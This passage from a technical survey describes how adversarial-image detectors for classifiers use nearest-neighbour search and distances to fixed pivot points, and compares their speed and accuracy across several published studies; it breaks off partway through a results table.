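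A change to the distance measure that helps at one layer can hurt at the next. In the OverFeat experiments, rescaling vectors to length 1, which makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours as cosine similarity does, raised accuracy by almost 9 points at pool5 but lowered it from 82.0% to 76.3% at fc6, the next layer. Whitening lowered accuracy at fc6 to 75.3%. Carrara and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, had already made the units at fc6 fairly independent, so there was less for whitening to correct.

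An engineer can identify some bad layer choices using clean images alone. If held-out images have few neighbours of their own class at a layer, votes at that layer carry little information. A layer too close to the output passes this check, because nearly all the neighbours of a clean image there have the right label, but it fails under attack, sometimes only under the stronger attacks. The engineer therefore needs separate results for each attack, including at least one many-step attack that was not used to choose the settings.

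## Searching faster while keeping the same score

Most exact detectors use exhaustive search only to get a list of neighbours with their labels or distances, so a faster search can replace it and leave the score unchanged. NNIF is an exception because it needs the ranks of particular training examples in the full list, and a fast search returns only the top of that list.

A fast search usually misses some neighbours. Its recall is the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbours that it returns, so a search that finds 72 of an input's 75 nearest neighbours has a recall of 0.96.

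### Hashing similar vectors to the same code

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) gives each vector a short code, chosen so that vectors close to each other often get the same one. The simplest version for cosine similarity uses random hyperplanes. A hyperplane through the origin cuts the space in two, and one bit of the code records which side a vector is on. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ get the same bit with probability

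$$P(\text{same bit}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

The hyperplane crosses the plane containing both vectors in a line through the origin, and the vectors get different bits exactly when this line passes between them. The line is equally likely to point in any direction within a half-turn, so this happens with probability $\theta/\pi$.

The full method works as follows:

1. Draw $b$ random hyperplanes, compute the $b$-bit code of every reference vector, and file each vector under its code. This makes one table.
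2. Repeat with new hyperplanes until there are $T$ tables.
3. For a new input, compute its code in each table and collect every reference vector filed under the same code. These are the candidates.
4. Compute the exact distance to each candidate and keep the $k$ closest.

A reference vector at angle $\theta$ becomes a candidate if all $b$ bits match in at least one table, which has probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{b}\right)^{T}.$$

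With 16 bits and 20 tables, a vector at 30 degrees matches on each bit with probability 5/6. All 16 bits match in a given table 5.4% of the time, so the vector turns up in at least one of the 20 tables about 67% of the time. The chance falls quickly as the angle grows:

| Angle to the input | Match in one table | Found in at least one of 20 tables |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 30° | 5.4% | 67% |
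| 45° | 1.0% | 18% |
| 60° | 0.15% | 3.0% |
| 90° | 0.0015% | 0.03% |

If almost all the vectors in a reference set of 50,000 were at right angles to the input, only about 15 would become candidates by chance. Computing the codes takes 320 dot products, so the whole search would take far less computation than calculating 50,000 distances.

Missing a third of the neighbours at 30 degrees is unacceptable for most purposes. Tripling the number of tables raises the chance of finding each one to 96%, but also triples the memory the tables use. Cutting the codes to 12 bits instead raises the chance to 91%, but makes accidental matches between vectors at right angles 16 times as common.

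Real representations are less convenient than this example because many layers output no negative numbers. Two vectors from such a layer are never more than 90 degrees apart, and those of unrelated images can be much closer. If the typical angle between unrelated images were 60 degrees, the same tables would return about 1,500 accidental candidates. Subtracting the average vector first spreads the angles out, but it also changes which neighbours are nearest, so a fair comparison requires the same subtraction in the exact version.

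An abnormal input causes the opposite problem. If its nearest neighbours are at 60 degrees, the tables will find only 3% of them and may return fewer than $k$ candidates. The detector should then fall back on exhaustive search rather than accept the input, since an almost empty list suggests that the input is far from the training data.

DkNN searches the long vectors of early layers with a hashing algorithm that Papernot and McDaniel took from a 2015 paper by Andoni and colleagues on hashing for angular distance. They describe the algorithm as data-dependent, meaning its hash functions are fitted to the stored vectors, whereas random hyperplanes are chosen without using those vectors. The percentages above therefore illustrate the principle but do not estimate DkNN's recall.

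In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) instead searched exhaustively, because they wanted the neighbours in the correct order, with exact distances, for a fairly large $k$. Their defence classifies an image by the votes of its $k = 75$ nearest neighbours at one layer. Exhaustive search is practical for one layer and the tens of thousands of training images in MNIST or CIFAR-10. For larger collections, they point to a neighbour-based defence by Dubey and colleagues, which used approximate search on more than a billion images.

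### Following links in a graph or searching a few clusters

Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) is among the most widely used indexes. It links each reference vector to others similar to it, forming a graph. The bottom layer of the graph contains every vector, and each layer above it contains far fewer. A search starts at the top layer and repeatedly moves to a linked vector that is closer to the input. When no linked vector is closer, the search drops down a layer and continues. This way, it quickly reaches roughly the right region.

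On the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the vectors closest to the query found so far. It repeatedly takes the closest vector whose links it has not yet followed, measures the distance from the query to each vector linked to it, and updates the list. It stops when the closest unexplored vector is farther from the query than the farthest one on the list. A longer list, set by the parameter ef, makes the search explore more vectors before it stops, which improves recall but takes more time.

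One value of ef doesn't suit every collection, or even every query in the same collection. In *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search*, Zhang and Miller (2025) set ef equal to the number of neighbours requested, which is the default in some systems. Average recall was 94% on a collection of 8.8 million text passages but only 69% on 1.8 million word vectors. Doubling ef raised the average on the text passages to 97%, yet about 1,000 of the 6,900 queries still had recall below 90%. On the word vectors, about 1,800 of 10,000 queries already had nearly perfect recall at the lower setting, so the extra work of a higher ef was wasted on them. Zhang and Miller therefore estimate a suitable ef for each query from the first distances the search measures.

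A cluster index, often called an inverted file or IVF index, is simpler. It divides the reference set into clusters, each with a centre. For a new input, the search measures the distance to every centre and exhaustively searches the closest few clusters, so it misses any neighbours in the other clusters. Increasing the number of clusters searched, called n_probe, improves recall but takes more time. With a million vectors in 1,000 equal clusters and n_probe at 10, the search computes 1,000 distances to centres and 10,000 to vectors, or about 1% of the exhaustive total.

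Both kinds of index normally save time but not memory, and a detector that checks ten layers needs ten indexes.

### Average recall can hide failures on unusual inputs

Engineers usually tune ef or n_probe until average recall on test queries reaches a target such as 0.99. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, found that with $k = 100$ and queries similar to the stored data, between 5.0% and 19.2% of queries fell below 0.99 recall even though the average met the target.

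The results were much worse for out-of-distribution queries. Loh and Lee tuned the indexes using stored vectors as test queries, as an engineer would have to without a record of real queries. They then sent queries of a different kind, such as text descriptions used to search for images. Between 51.4% and 99.6% of these queries had a recall below 0.99. Average recall fell to 0.37 for one cluster index with $k = 10$.

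A detector is likely to have this problem, because the obvious way to tune its index is with clean images, which are unlike the inputs it is meant to catch. However, adversarial images may be easier to search for than text queries in an image collection. PGD, for example, often pushes an image deep into the wrong class at late layers, where it has plenty of close neighbours. An image at an earlier layer, or between two classes, could be much harder. In their tests, Loh and Lee addressed the problem by tuning on queries from the same source as the real ones. Where an index could still reach the target average, this reduced the share of queries below 0.99 to between 4.5% and 18.7%, about the same as for ordinary queries. For a detector, this means including adversarial and out-of-distribution images when choosing ef or n_probe.

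### Guaranteeing recall for each query

Loh and Lee also propose a search method, PQR-Search, that guarantees recall for each query separately. The user picks a target recall $\tau$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and for every query the method ensures that

$$\Pr[\text{recall} < \tau] \le \delta.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the target is all the true neighbours. The probability comes from a random rotation that the index applies to the vectors, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the queries and also holds for out-of-distribution inputs.

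PQR-Search divides the reference set into clusters and stores a short code for each vector, with one bit per coordinate of its rotated offset from the cluster centre. For each query it then

- computes exact distances to the vectors in the two closest clusters and takes the $k$-th smallest as a radius, since no true neighbour can be farther away than that,
- uses the codes to estimate the distance to every other vector, and discards those that fall outside the radius by a safe margin, and
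- computes exact distances to the rest, shrinking the radius as it finds closer vectors.

The random rotation gives the errors in these estimates a known distribution, which determines how wide the margin must be. Ordinary indexes cannot offer such a guarantee because they skip most of the reference set. PQR-Search goes through the whole set, so its running time still grows with $N$, but for most vectors it reads only a short code. In Loh and Lee's tests of exact search, it computed exact distances for at most 1.3% of the vectors on most datasets, and for 21% on the hardest dataset.

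The tests compared PQR-Search with exhaustive search in FAISS, a widely used similarity-search library, on collections of about 1 million to 10 million vectors. Half the tests required exact results with $\delta = 0.01$, and half required an expected recall of at least 0.9. The geometric mean speedup was 22.9 times with one processor thread, 53.3 times with 32 threads, and 26.4 times when PQR-Search processed 1,000 queries together. The smallest speedup with one thread was 3.3 times. An HNSW index tuned to an average recall of 0.99 was still 2.5 times as fast as PQR-Search on single queries, so the guarantee slows single queries by roughly that factor.

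When a detector checks several layers, the failure probabilities add up. With ten layers and $\delta = 0.01$ at each, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 10%. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 lowers this maximum to 1%, and in Loh and Lee's tests it increased running time by only 8 to 14%.

The guarantee assumes that nobody chooses queries using knowledge of the rotation, so it no longer applies if an attacker has seen the rotation or the stored codes. For security use, the operator therefore has to keep the random seed secret.

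Some queries also take much longer than others. In exact search with one thread, the slowest 1% of queries took at least 1.09 to 4.86 times as long as the median query, depending on the dataset. The long tails occurred mainly with out-of-distribution queries, though one text collection with ordinary queries had one too. Queries were slow when their $k$-th neighbour was not much closer than an average vector, because the codes then ruled out fewer vectors. Inputs far from all the training data, which a detector would treat as suspicious, fit this description and so may be slow to check.

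An operator who measures speed on clean traffic could therefore underestimate how much an attack would slow the service, and an attacker could send abnormal inputs just to cause that slowdown. Stopping every search after a fixed time would make things worse, because it would cut short the searches that matter most. Even so, all 43,600 queries that Loh and Lee timed individually finished faster than exhaustive search, although the narrowest margin was only 6%.

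### Keeping a sample of the training data

It is simpler to search a smaller reference set exhaustively, which saves memory as well as time. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested how much accuracy this loses. Their score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour at the penultimate layer, after rescaling every vector to length 1. They used the full ImageNet training set with $k = 1{,}000$, then a random 1% of it with $k = 10$. The inputs to detect were out-of-distribution photographs from four other collections, not attacks.

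They ran the comparison on a network with ordinary training and on one with contrastive training, which pulls the representations of each class together. In the table, the threshold always accepts 95% of clean images, so the false-positive rate is 5%:

| Training | Reference set | Out-of-distribution images flagged | AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 45.3% | 0.844 | 10.31 ms |
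| Ordinary | 1% | 45.7% | 0.846 | 7.04 ms |
| Contrastive | All | 61.5% | 0.909 | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive | 1% | 60.8% | 0.906 | 7.04 ms |

Discarding 99% of the reference set barely affected detection. Detection with the remaining 1% took 7.04 milliseconds, the same as methods that use only the network's output, so searching the small sample added no measurable time. Searching the full set exhaustively added only about 3 milliseconds. For one layer of 2,048 numbers, an engineer should therefore time the exhaustive search before building a replacement.

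The sample works well here because $k$ shrinks in proportion to it. The 1,000th neighbour among 1.28 million images and the 10th among 12,800 both mark the distance within which about 0.08% of the data lies. The smaller sample makes the estimate of this distance only slightly noisier. If the data around a point spread out in $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours grows as the distance to the power $m$, so the relative error in the distance is only $1/m$ of the relative error in the count. With $k = 10$, the count is uncertain by about 32%, which in 20 dimensions makes the distance uncertain by only 1.6%.

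Sampling the training data makes a vote among neighbours' labels noisier. If half of an input's neighbours belong to the predicted class, a vote among 10 of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among 1,000. DkNN's setting of $k = 75$ would shrink to less than one neighbour in a 1% sample. Keeping 20% of the data and 15 neighbours would be more realistic. Sampling each class separately would also keep rare classes from disappearing. These figures suggest that the results of Sun and colleagues will carry over better to detectors that use distances than to those that use labels, but they don't measure how well either would detect attacks.

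Sampling affects LID most, because LID is meant to be a local measure. In the random batches of 100 images that Ma and colleagues used, an input's 20th-nearest neighbour is about as far away as its 10,000th-nearest in a training set of 50,000. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so those 10,000 neighbours must come from at least two classes. Reducing $k$ does not fix this, since even the nearest image in a batch corresponds to roughly the 500th neighbour in the full set. The published detector therefore measures how distances spread across a large part of the data rather than close to the input.

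### Keeping only some of the features

Exhaustive search is also faster when the vectors are shorter. MeetSafe, a detector from 2025, starts with a random pool of up to 500 hidden features and keeps the 10 that FGSM images change most relative to their normal variation. It then draws random subsets of these 10 features, uses the input's 8 nearest neighbours to estimate how densely the training data surround it in each subset, and combines the estimates. Using only a few features also avoids a problem with long vectors, where all the distances become similar and no single feature has much effect.

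The density is one of three scores that MeetSafe combines. The second comes from whitening, which looks for unusual variation in the directions where normal images vary least. The third comes from feature squeezing, which checks whether the network's output changes when the image is blurred or has fewer colour levels. A statistical model fitted to clean images flags an input if its combination of scores is rarer than those of 90% of clean images, so it wrongly flags about one clean image in ten.

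MeetSafe's headline detection accuracy is 96% on classic attacks, 79% on white-box attacks and 74% on adaptive ones, but the detailed results vary far more. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 network, accuracy was 67% for FGSM and 73% for DeepFool. FGSM accuracy reached 93% when the network was trained with a method that makes its outputs more distinctive. On STL-10, which has larger pictures, accuracy ranged from 49% to 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

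MeetSafe's neighbour-based score contributes less than the rest of the detector. Removing it on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 5 points for CW and 12 for DeepFool, and raised it by 3 for FGSM. Removing the whitening score lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. So MeetSafe is only weak evidence that 10 features can replace a full representation in a neighbour search.

MeetSafe's developers claim that it is at least 2.3 times as fast as the methods they compared it with. But the timing experiment they describe compares MeetSafe with the ResNet-50 classifier it protects, and the ratio between their running times on large inputs is about 2.3. This does not show that MeetSafe is faster than other detectors. Computing a distance over 10 features does take far fewer steps than computing one over 2,048, but MeetSafe repeats the calculation for many subsets, which offsets part of the saving.

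### What a missed neighbour does to each score

When a search misses a true neighbour, the next-nearest vector takes its place. The effect depends on the score. Suppose the network predicts "bus", $k = 3$, and the four nearest training images are a panda at distance 1, a bus at 2, a panda at 4 and a bus at 5.

| Neighbour missed | Vote for "bus" | $k$-th distance | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
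| None | 1/3 | 4 | 1.44 |
| Panda at 1 | 2/3 | 5 | 2.63 |
| Bus at 2 | 1/3 | 5 | 1.64 |
| Panda at 4 | 2/3 | 5 | 1.19 |

Missing a neighbour changes the vote only if its replacement has a different label, and then by at most $1/k$. With $k = 75$ and a recall of at least 0.9, the search misses at most 7 neighbours, so the vote is off by no more than 9.3 percentage points. For most inputs this would not change the decision.

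When an approximate search misses a true neighbour, the $k$-th distance can only increase, which makes the input look more suspicious. If recall is worst on abnormal inputs, these errors may even help a distance-based detector flag them. The threshold must come from scores produced by the same approximate search; otherwise, the longer distances will cause extra false alarms on clean images.

Missing a neighbour can raise or lower the LID estimate. Missing a very close neighbour raises it, because the remaining distances are more alike, while missing the farthest one lowers it here. The regression that combines LID values across layers can correct for a consistent shift if it is trained on estimates from the same index, but it can't correct for errors that vary from one input to the next.

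When the score depends on neighbours' votes, which neighbours the search misses may matter more than how many. At late layers, the clusters in an IVF index may roughly match the classes. An adversarial image near the edge of the bus cluster might then have its panda neighbours in the next cluster, which a search with n_probe set to 1 would never examine. Recall might still be high, because most of the neighbours are buses, but the search would miss the few votes that reveal the attack. The opposite error could occur at Carrara and colleagues' strictest threshold, which reacts to a handful of votes in a thousand. A clean image could be flagged because the search missed a few votes for its predicted class.

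### Testing against exhaustive search

Search recall alone therefore cannot show whether a faster search preserves detection. Loh and Lee found a similar problem when they counted the five most common tags among each query's results. Indexes with an average recall of 0.99 gave a different answer from exact search for up to 27% of queries. A detector's vote is less easily changed than a ranking of five tags, but average recall is an equally poor guide to whether it changes.

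The better test is to run the exact detector and the fast one on the same network and images. Exhaustive search is too slow for some services, but it is usually manageable offline for a few thousand images. An engineer would

1. collect clean images, out-of-distribution images and successful adversarial images from several attacks, none of them used for tuning,
2. score every image with both versions of the detector,
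3. set a separate threshold for each version on other clean images, so that both have the same false-positive rate, such as 1%, and
4. compare the true-positive rates for each attack, along with the recall and the slowest 1% of search times for each group of images.

Counting the individual decisions that change makes small losses easier to see. If the fast version misses 12 of 1,000 adversarial images that the exact one caught, and catches 5 that the exact one missed, the net loss is 0.7 percentage points. A difference that small would be hard to detect with two separate tests of 1,000 images each, because a true-positive rate of 80% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.3 points.

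The engineer needs to repeat the test whenever the reference set changes. When Loh and Lee tuned a cluster index once and then replaced a tenth of its vectors five times, the share of queries with a recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3%. Retraining the network makes every stored representation out of date, so the engineer has to rebuild the whole index.

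## Replacing neighbours with distances to fixed reference points

A detector can avoid the search entirely by measuring each input's distance to a few fixed reference points, or pivots, which the engineer chooses before deployment. However, the detector then no longer identifies which training examples are close to the input.

### How search indexes use pivots

Pivots come from metric indexing, a branch of database research that speeds up exact searches. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Indexing Metric Spaces for Exact Similarity Search*, survey the methods, which work for images, DNA strings or any other objects as long as the distance $d$ between them is a metric. A metric has four properties:

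- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$,
- $d(x,y) \ge 0$,
- $d(x,y) = 0$ only when $x$ and $y$ are identical, and
- $d(x,y) \le d(x,p) + d(p,y)$ for any third object $p$.

The last property, the triangle inequality, means that a detour through $p$ is never shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance has all four properties.

Given pivots $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the pivoted embedding of $x$ is the list of its distances to them:

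$$\phi(x) = \bigl(d(x,p_1),\, d(x,p_2),\, \dots,\, d(x,p_m)\bigr).$$

The triangle inequality limits how much two embeddings can differ. Going from $x$ to $p$ through $y$ gives $d(x,p) \le d(x,y) + d(y,p)$, so $d(x,p) - d(y,p) \le d(x,y)$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the same limit on $d(y,p) - d(x,p)$. Therefore

$$|d(x,p) - d(y,p)| \le d(x,y).$$

This holds for every pivot, so corresponding entries of the two embeddings differ by at most the distance between the points, and points that are close together stay close in the embedding.

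An index called LAESA uses this inequality to skip distance calculations. It stores every object's distances to the pivots. Suppose we want every object within distance 5 of a query, and the query is 10 away from some pivot. An object only 3 away from that pivot must be at least 7 away from the query, so LAESA discards it without calculating the distance. It calculates the exact distance to every object it can't rule out this way, so it never misses a match.

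The shortcut saves little when distances are similar, as they often are between vectors with many dimensions. Chen and colleagues measure this with the intrinsic dimensionality $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between objects. A mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 give a value of 50. In such data, two objects' distances to a pivot usually differ by only 1 or 2, which is too little to rule out any object in a search with a radius of 5.

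Pivots may therefore be a poor way to speed up exact neighbour search in a deep network's representations. But a detector can use an image's distances to the pivots as evidence, without ruling out any candidate neighbours. This only requires the pattern of distances to differ between adversarial and clean images.

### Distant points can have the same embedding

By the inequality, points that are close together have similar embeddings, but the converse can fail. For example, if the pivots are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the points $(2, 1.5)$ and $(2, -1.5)$ are both $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ away from each pivot. Both points therefore map to $(2.5, 2.5)$, although they are 3 apart.

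A third pivot at $(0,3)$ separates the two points, because it is 2.5 from the upper point and 4.92 from the lower one. A third pivot at $(8,0)$ would not separate them, because it lies on the line through the first two pivots. The two points are mirror images across that line, so every pivot on it is equally far from both.

*High-Dimensional Simplexes for Supermetric Search* (Connor, Vadicamo and Rabitti, 2017) calculates how far apart two such points could be. It converts an object's distances to the pivots into a position along the line, plane or higher-dimensional space that contains the pivots, plus a height above it. In the example, both points have position 2 and height 1.5, so they are 0 apart if they are on the same side of the line and $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$ apart if they are on opposite sides. The two original pivots cannot narrow this range.

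Collisions are more common in high dimensions. With Euclidean distance, $m$ pivots span a subspace of at most $m - 1$ dimensions. The embedding records a point's projection onto this subspace and its distance from it, but not the direction in which it lies from the subspace. With 10 pivots in a layer of 512 features, that direction can vary in at least 503 dimensions. An attack could move the representation a long way in those dimensions without changing any of the 10 distances, provided that it kept the distance from the subspace the same.

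Cosine similarity needs separate treatment because it is not a metric. Even $1 - \cos$, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps measure 0.29 each, but the direct route measures 1. However, a similar bound still holds. If $a$, $b$ and $p$ have length 1, then

$$|\cos(a,p) - \cos(b,p)| = |(a-b)\cdot p| \le \lVert a - b\rVert_2.$$

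Vectors that point in nearly the same direction therefore have nearly the same cosine similarity to every pivot.

### Following an image through 16 layers

Carrara and colleagues applied the pivoted embedding to adversarial images in 2018, a year after they proposed the vote score, inspired in part by the work of Connor and colleagues. Like Papernot and McDaniel, they expected an adversarial image to take a different path through the layers from clean images of the class the network assigns it.

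Their classifier was ResNet-50, a network for ImageNet's 1,000 classes whose main part consists of 16 blocks of layers. They averaged each feature in a block's output over all positions in the image. For each block and class, they then chose a pivot from the $K$ training images of that class, whose representations are $o_1, \dots, o_K$. They tested two kinds of pivot, the centroid and the medoid:

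$$p_{\text{centroid}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} o_j, \qquad p_{\text{medoid}} = \underset{x \in \{o_1,\dots,o_K\}}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - o_j \rVert_2.$$

The centroid of a class is the average of its images and usually matches no real image, while the medoid is the training image with the smallest total distance to the rest of its class. Finding the medoid of a class of 1,280 images requires computing about 800,000 distances, but this only has to be done once.

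For each new image, the detector

1. runs the image through ResNet-50 and collects the 16 averaged outputs,
2. measures the distance or cosine similarity from each output to the 1,000 pivots of that block,
3. feeds the 16 lists of 1,000 numbers, in order, to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, and
4. converts the final summary into a probability that the image is adversarial.

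A made-up example with three layers and two classes shows what the LSTM might pick up. The network labels both images "bus":

| Layer | Ordinary bus: distance to panda, bus | Altered panda: distance to panda, bus |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Middle | 7, 4 | 4, 7 |
| Late | 9, 2 | 8, 3 |

The two images look much the same at the late layer, but the altered panda stands out because it was closer to the panda pivot at earlier layers.

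The embedding contains 16,000 numbers, slightly more than the 15,104 in the averaged outputs of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. But it describes every block in terms of the same 1,000 classes, so the LSTM can compare one block with the next. Carrara and colleagues report no detector trained directly on the averaged outputs, so it is unclear how much of their detector's success depends on the pivots.

### What the detector caught

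Carrara and colleagues started with 1,000 images made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, divided into 700 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. They attacked every image with L-BFGS, FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that also carries over the direction of earlier steps. They split the data by original image, so no test image was an altered copy of a training image.

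They also tried a plain network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which receives all 16,000 numbers at once. The table gives the AUC of each version:

| Pivot | Measure | Detector | All attacks | L-BFGS | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid | Cosine | LSTM | 0.988 | 0.854 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Medoid | Euclidean | LSTM | 0.982 | 0.743 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Medoid | Cosine | MLP | 0.968 | 0.551 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
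| Medoid | Euclidean | MLP | 0.975 | 0.681 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Centroid | Cosine | LSTM | 0.821 | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Centroid | Euclidean | LSTM | 0.818 | 0.482 | 0.854 | 0.816 |
| Centroid | Cosine | MLP | 0.832 | 0.388 | 0.694 | 0.878 |
| Centroid | Euclidean | MLP | 0.936 | 0.626 | 0.820 | 0.989 |

The best version also reached an AUC of 0.997 on BIM and MI-FGSM. Its overall AUC of 0.988 mostly reflects results on the FGSM family of attacks, which produced 3,054 of the 3,254 adversarial test images. Averaging the AUCs for the five attacks with equal weight gives 0.968. At the equal-error threshold, accuracy was about 99% on the FGSM family but only 80% on L-BFGS.

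Reading the layers in order helped most on L-BFGS, where the LSTM scored 0.854 and the MLP 0.551 with the same medoids and cosine similarity. On PGD the MLP did just as well. The LSTM also has about a quarter as many weights as the MLP (0.4 million versus 1.6 million), which Carrara and colleagues suggest made it less likely to memorise its small training set.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. It was trained and tested on the same five attacks, and the attacker did not know about it. The FGSM family could change pixel values by up to 20 to 80 steps out of 255, whereas researchers often allow only 8. L-BFGS changes were usually smaller, but the most-changed pixel still moved by about 20 steps on average. The test also used only 200 clean images, so a false-positive rate of 1% means two images, and the test can't reliably measure the low rates that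 most services need.

Carrara and colleagues did not compare the detector's running time or accuracy with those of a neighbour search on the same images. The detector requires less computation by design, since it computes 1,000 distances per block instead of more than a million, but how much accuracy it loses is unknown.

### Why medoids may work better than centroids

Carrara and colleagues do not explain the large gap between medoids and centroids. One cause may be that a class can form several clusters. Suppose five images of a class have representations at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 along a line. The centroid is at 4 and the medoid is at 0. An abnormal input at 4 resembles none of the five images, yet it is at distance 0 from the centroid, closer than any of them. Its distance from the medoid is 4, whereas three of the five images are at distance 0 from the medoid.

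Early layers could add to the problem because they do not separate the classes well. The 1,000 centroids probably lie close together there, so a new input is nearly the same distance from all of them. Medoids are real images with their own peculiarities, so they are more spread out, and distances to them locate a new input more precisely.

The choice of detector matters too. With Euclidean distances to centroids, the MLP scored 0.936 and the LSTM 0.818. The distances evidently contained useful information that the LSTM did not learn, perhaps because it was trained on only 700 original images.

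*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) used the method to protect a face-recognition network and found a much smaller gap. The classes were 500 people, and distances were again measured at 16 blocks. For targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong person, the LSTM with cosine similarity had an average AUC of 0.960 with medoids and 0.948 with centroids. With the MLP and Euclidean distance, centroids did slightly better than medoids (0.916 compared with 0.912). Photographs of one person may form a single cluster more often than photographs of one ImageNet class do. That would fit the cluster explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

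### Smaller changes and unfamiliar attacks

Massoli and colleagues also tested the CW attack, and compared targeted attacks with untargeted ones, which accept any wrong answer. These are the AUCs of their best detector, the LSTM with medoids and cosine similarity:

| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| CW | 0.904 | 0.599 |

Untargeted CW images were almost undetectable. Massoli and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack finds the nearest wrong class, so the representation hardly has to move. They also found that untargeted attacks ended up closer, on average, to the centroid of the wrong class than targeted ones did. Like the vote score, distances to classes provide little evidence of an attack when the true and wrong classes are close together.

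The study also tested the detectors on an attack they had not been trained on. This attack altered a photograph until its representation resembled that of another person, rather than aiming for a wrong label. The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.98 on the targeted version, which suggests that they had learned something more general than features specific to BIM and CW. On the untargeted version, the best result was 0.70. The LSTM with cosine similarity, which had done best on the familiar attacks, scored between 0.53 and 0.57, close to chance.

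### Replacing the trained detector with a threshold

Distances to pivots can also serve as a score without a second network. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute the centroid of each CIFAR-10 class at each block of a network. For each class, they then compute a weighted sum of a new image's cosine similarities to that class's centroids across the blocks. They flag the image if the highest of the 10 sums is below a threshold. They leave out the last layers because adversarial images closely match the wrong class there.

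Sun and colleagues tested the score on 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images. They made the adversarial images using AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The score detected 80.3% of the adversarial images on ResNet-20, and they report an accuracy of 82.8% on the more standard ResNet-18. They did not train the detector on attacks, but they did use adversarial images to set the threshold.

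The paper gives no false-positive rate, but a further experiment puts a lower limit on it. Every flagged image was reclassified using the middle layers, while the rest kept the network's own label. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 82.8% on ResNet-20 and from 92.2% to 80.0% on ResNet-18. Only flagged images could change label, so the detector must have flagged at least 9% of clean images on ResNet-20 and 12% on ResNet-18. Reclassification also raised accuracy on adversarial images from about 5% to between 44% and 46%, so the middle layers still held some evidence of what the images showed.

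Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, do without class pivots. Their method suits residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which each block adds a correction $r$ to its input. The detector records two numbers per block, the average squared size of the correction and its cosine similarity to a vector of ones:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert r\rVert_2^2,\ \cos(r, \mathbf{1})\right).$$

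The size measures distance from zero, so the pivots are in effect the zero vector and the vector of ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image as clean or adversarial. A network with 50 blocks needs only 100 numbers per image, regardless of how many classes it has.

Karkar and colleagues found that the sizes alone detected attacks well, so how far each block moves the representation seems to provide some evidence of an attack, regardless of which class it moves towards. They report that the full method compares favourably with other detectors on both familiar and new attacks. Like the LSTM, the random forest needs adversarial images for training.

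### Checking whether the nearest class changes

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, use only clean images to build their detector. They compute one centroid per class at the last layer before classification, then look at the centroids and the new image through several random projections. A random projection multiplies a vector of length $d$ by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter vector of length $k$. The method works as follows:

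1. Draw $M$ random matrices, each with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, using numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Multiply the image's representation and every class centroid by each matrix.
3. In each of the $M$ resulting subspaces, record the class of the nearest centroid.
4. Find the most common class and the share of subspaces that chose it. Flag the image if this share is below a threshold $\alpha$.

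With $M = 8$, a clean bus photograph might be nearest to "bus" in all eight subspaces, giving a share of 1. If an altered panda photograph is nearest to "bus" in four, "panda" in three and "dog" in one, its share is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.75 would flag it. The detector computes this share without using the classifier's answer.

Clean images should give consistent answers because, by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections roughly preserve relative distances if $k$ is large enough. Drenkow and colleagues mostly used $k = 16$, where a projected distance is typically off by about 18%, or $1/\sqrt{2k}$. Errors of this size will hardly ever change which centroid is nearest if the two nearest are at distances 10 and 30, but often will if they are at 10 and 11.

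The share therefore seems to measure how clearly one class is the nearest. Drenkow and colleagues suggest instead that attacks exploit fragile features, which each random projection weights differently. Either explanation could account for their results. When they raised $k$ from 16 to 128, the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.964 to 0.918, as expected if smaller errors caused fewer changes of class. A simpler detector could compare the distances to the two nearest centroids, but they did not test this.

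They tested the method on several networks. The AUCs for ResNet-18 were:

| Test | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
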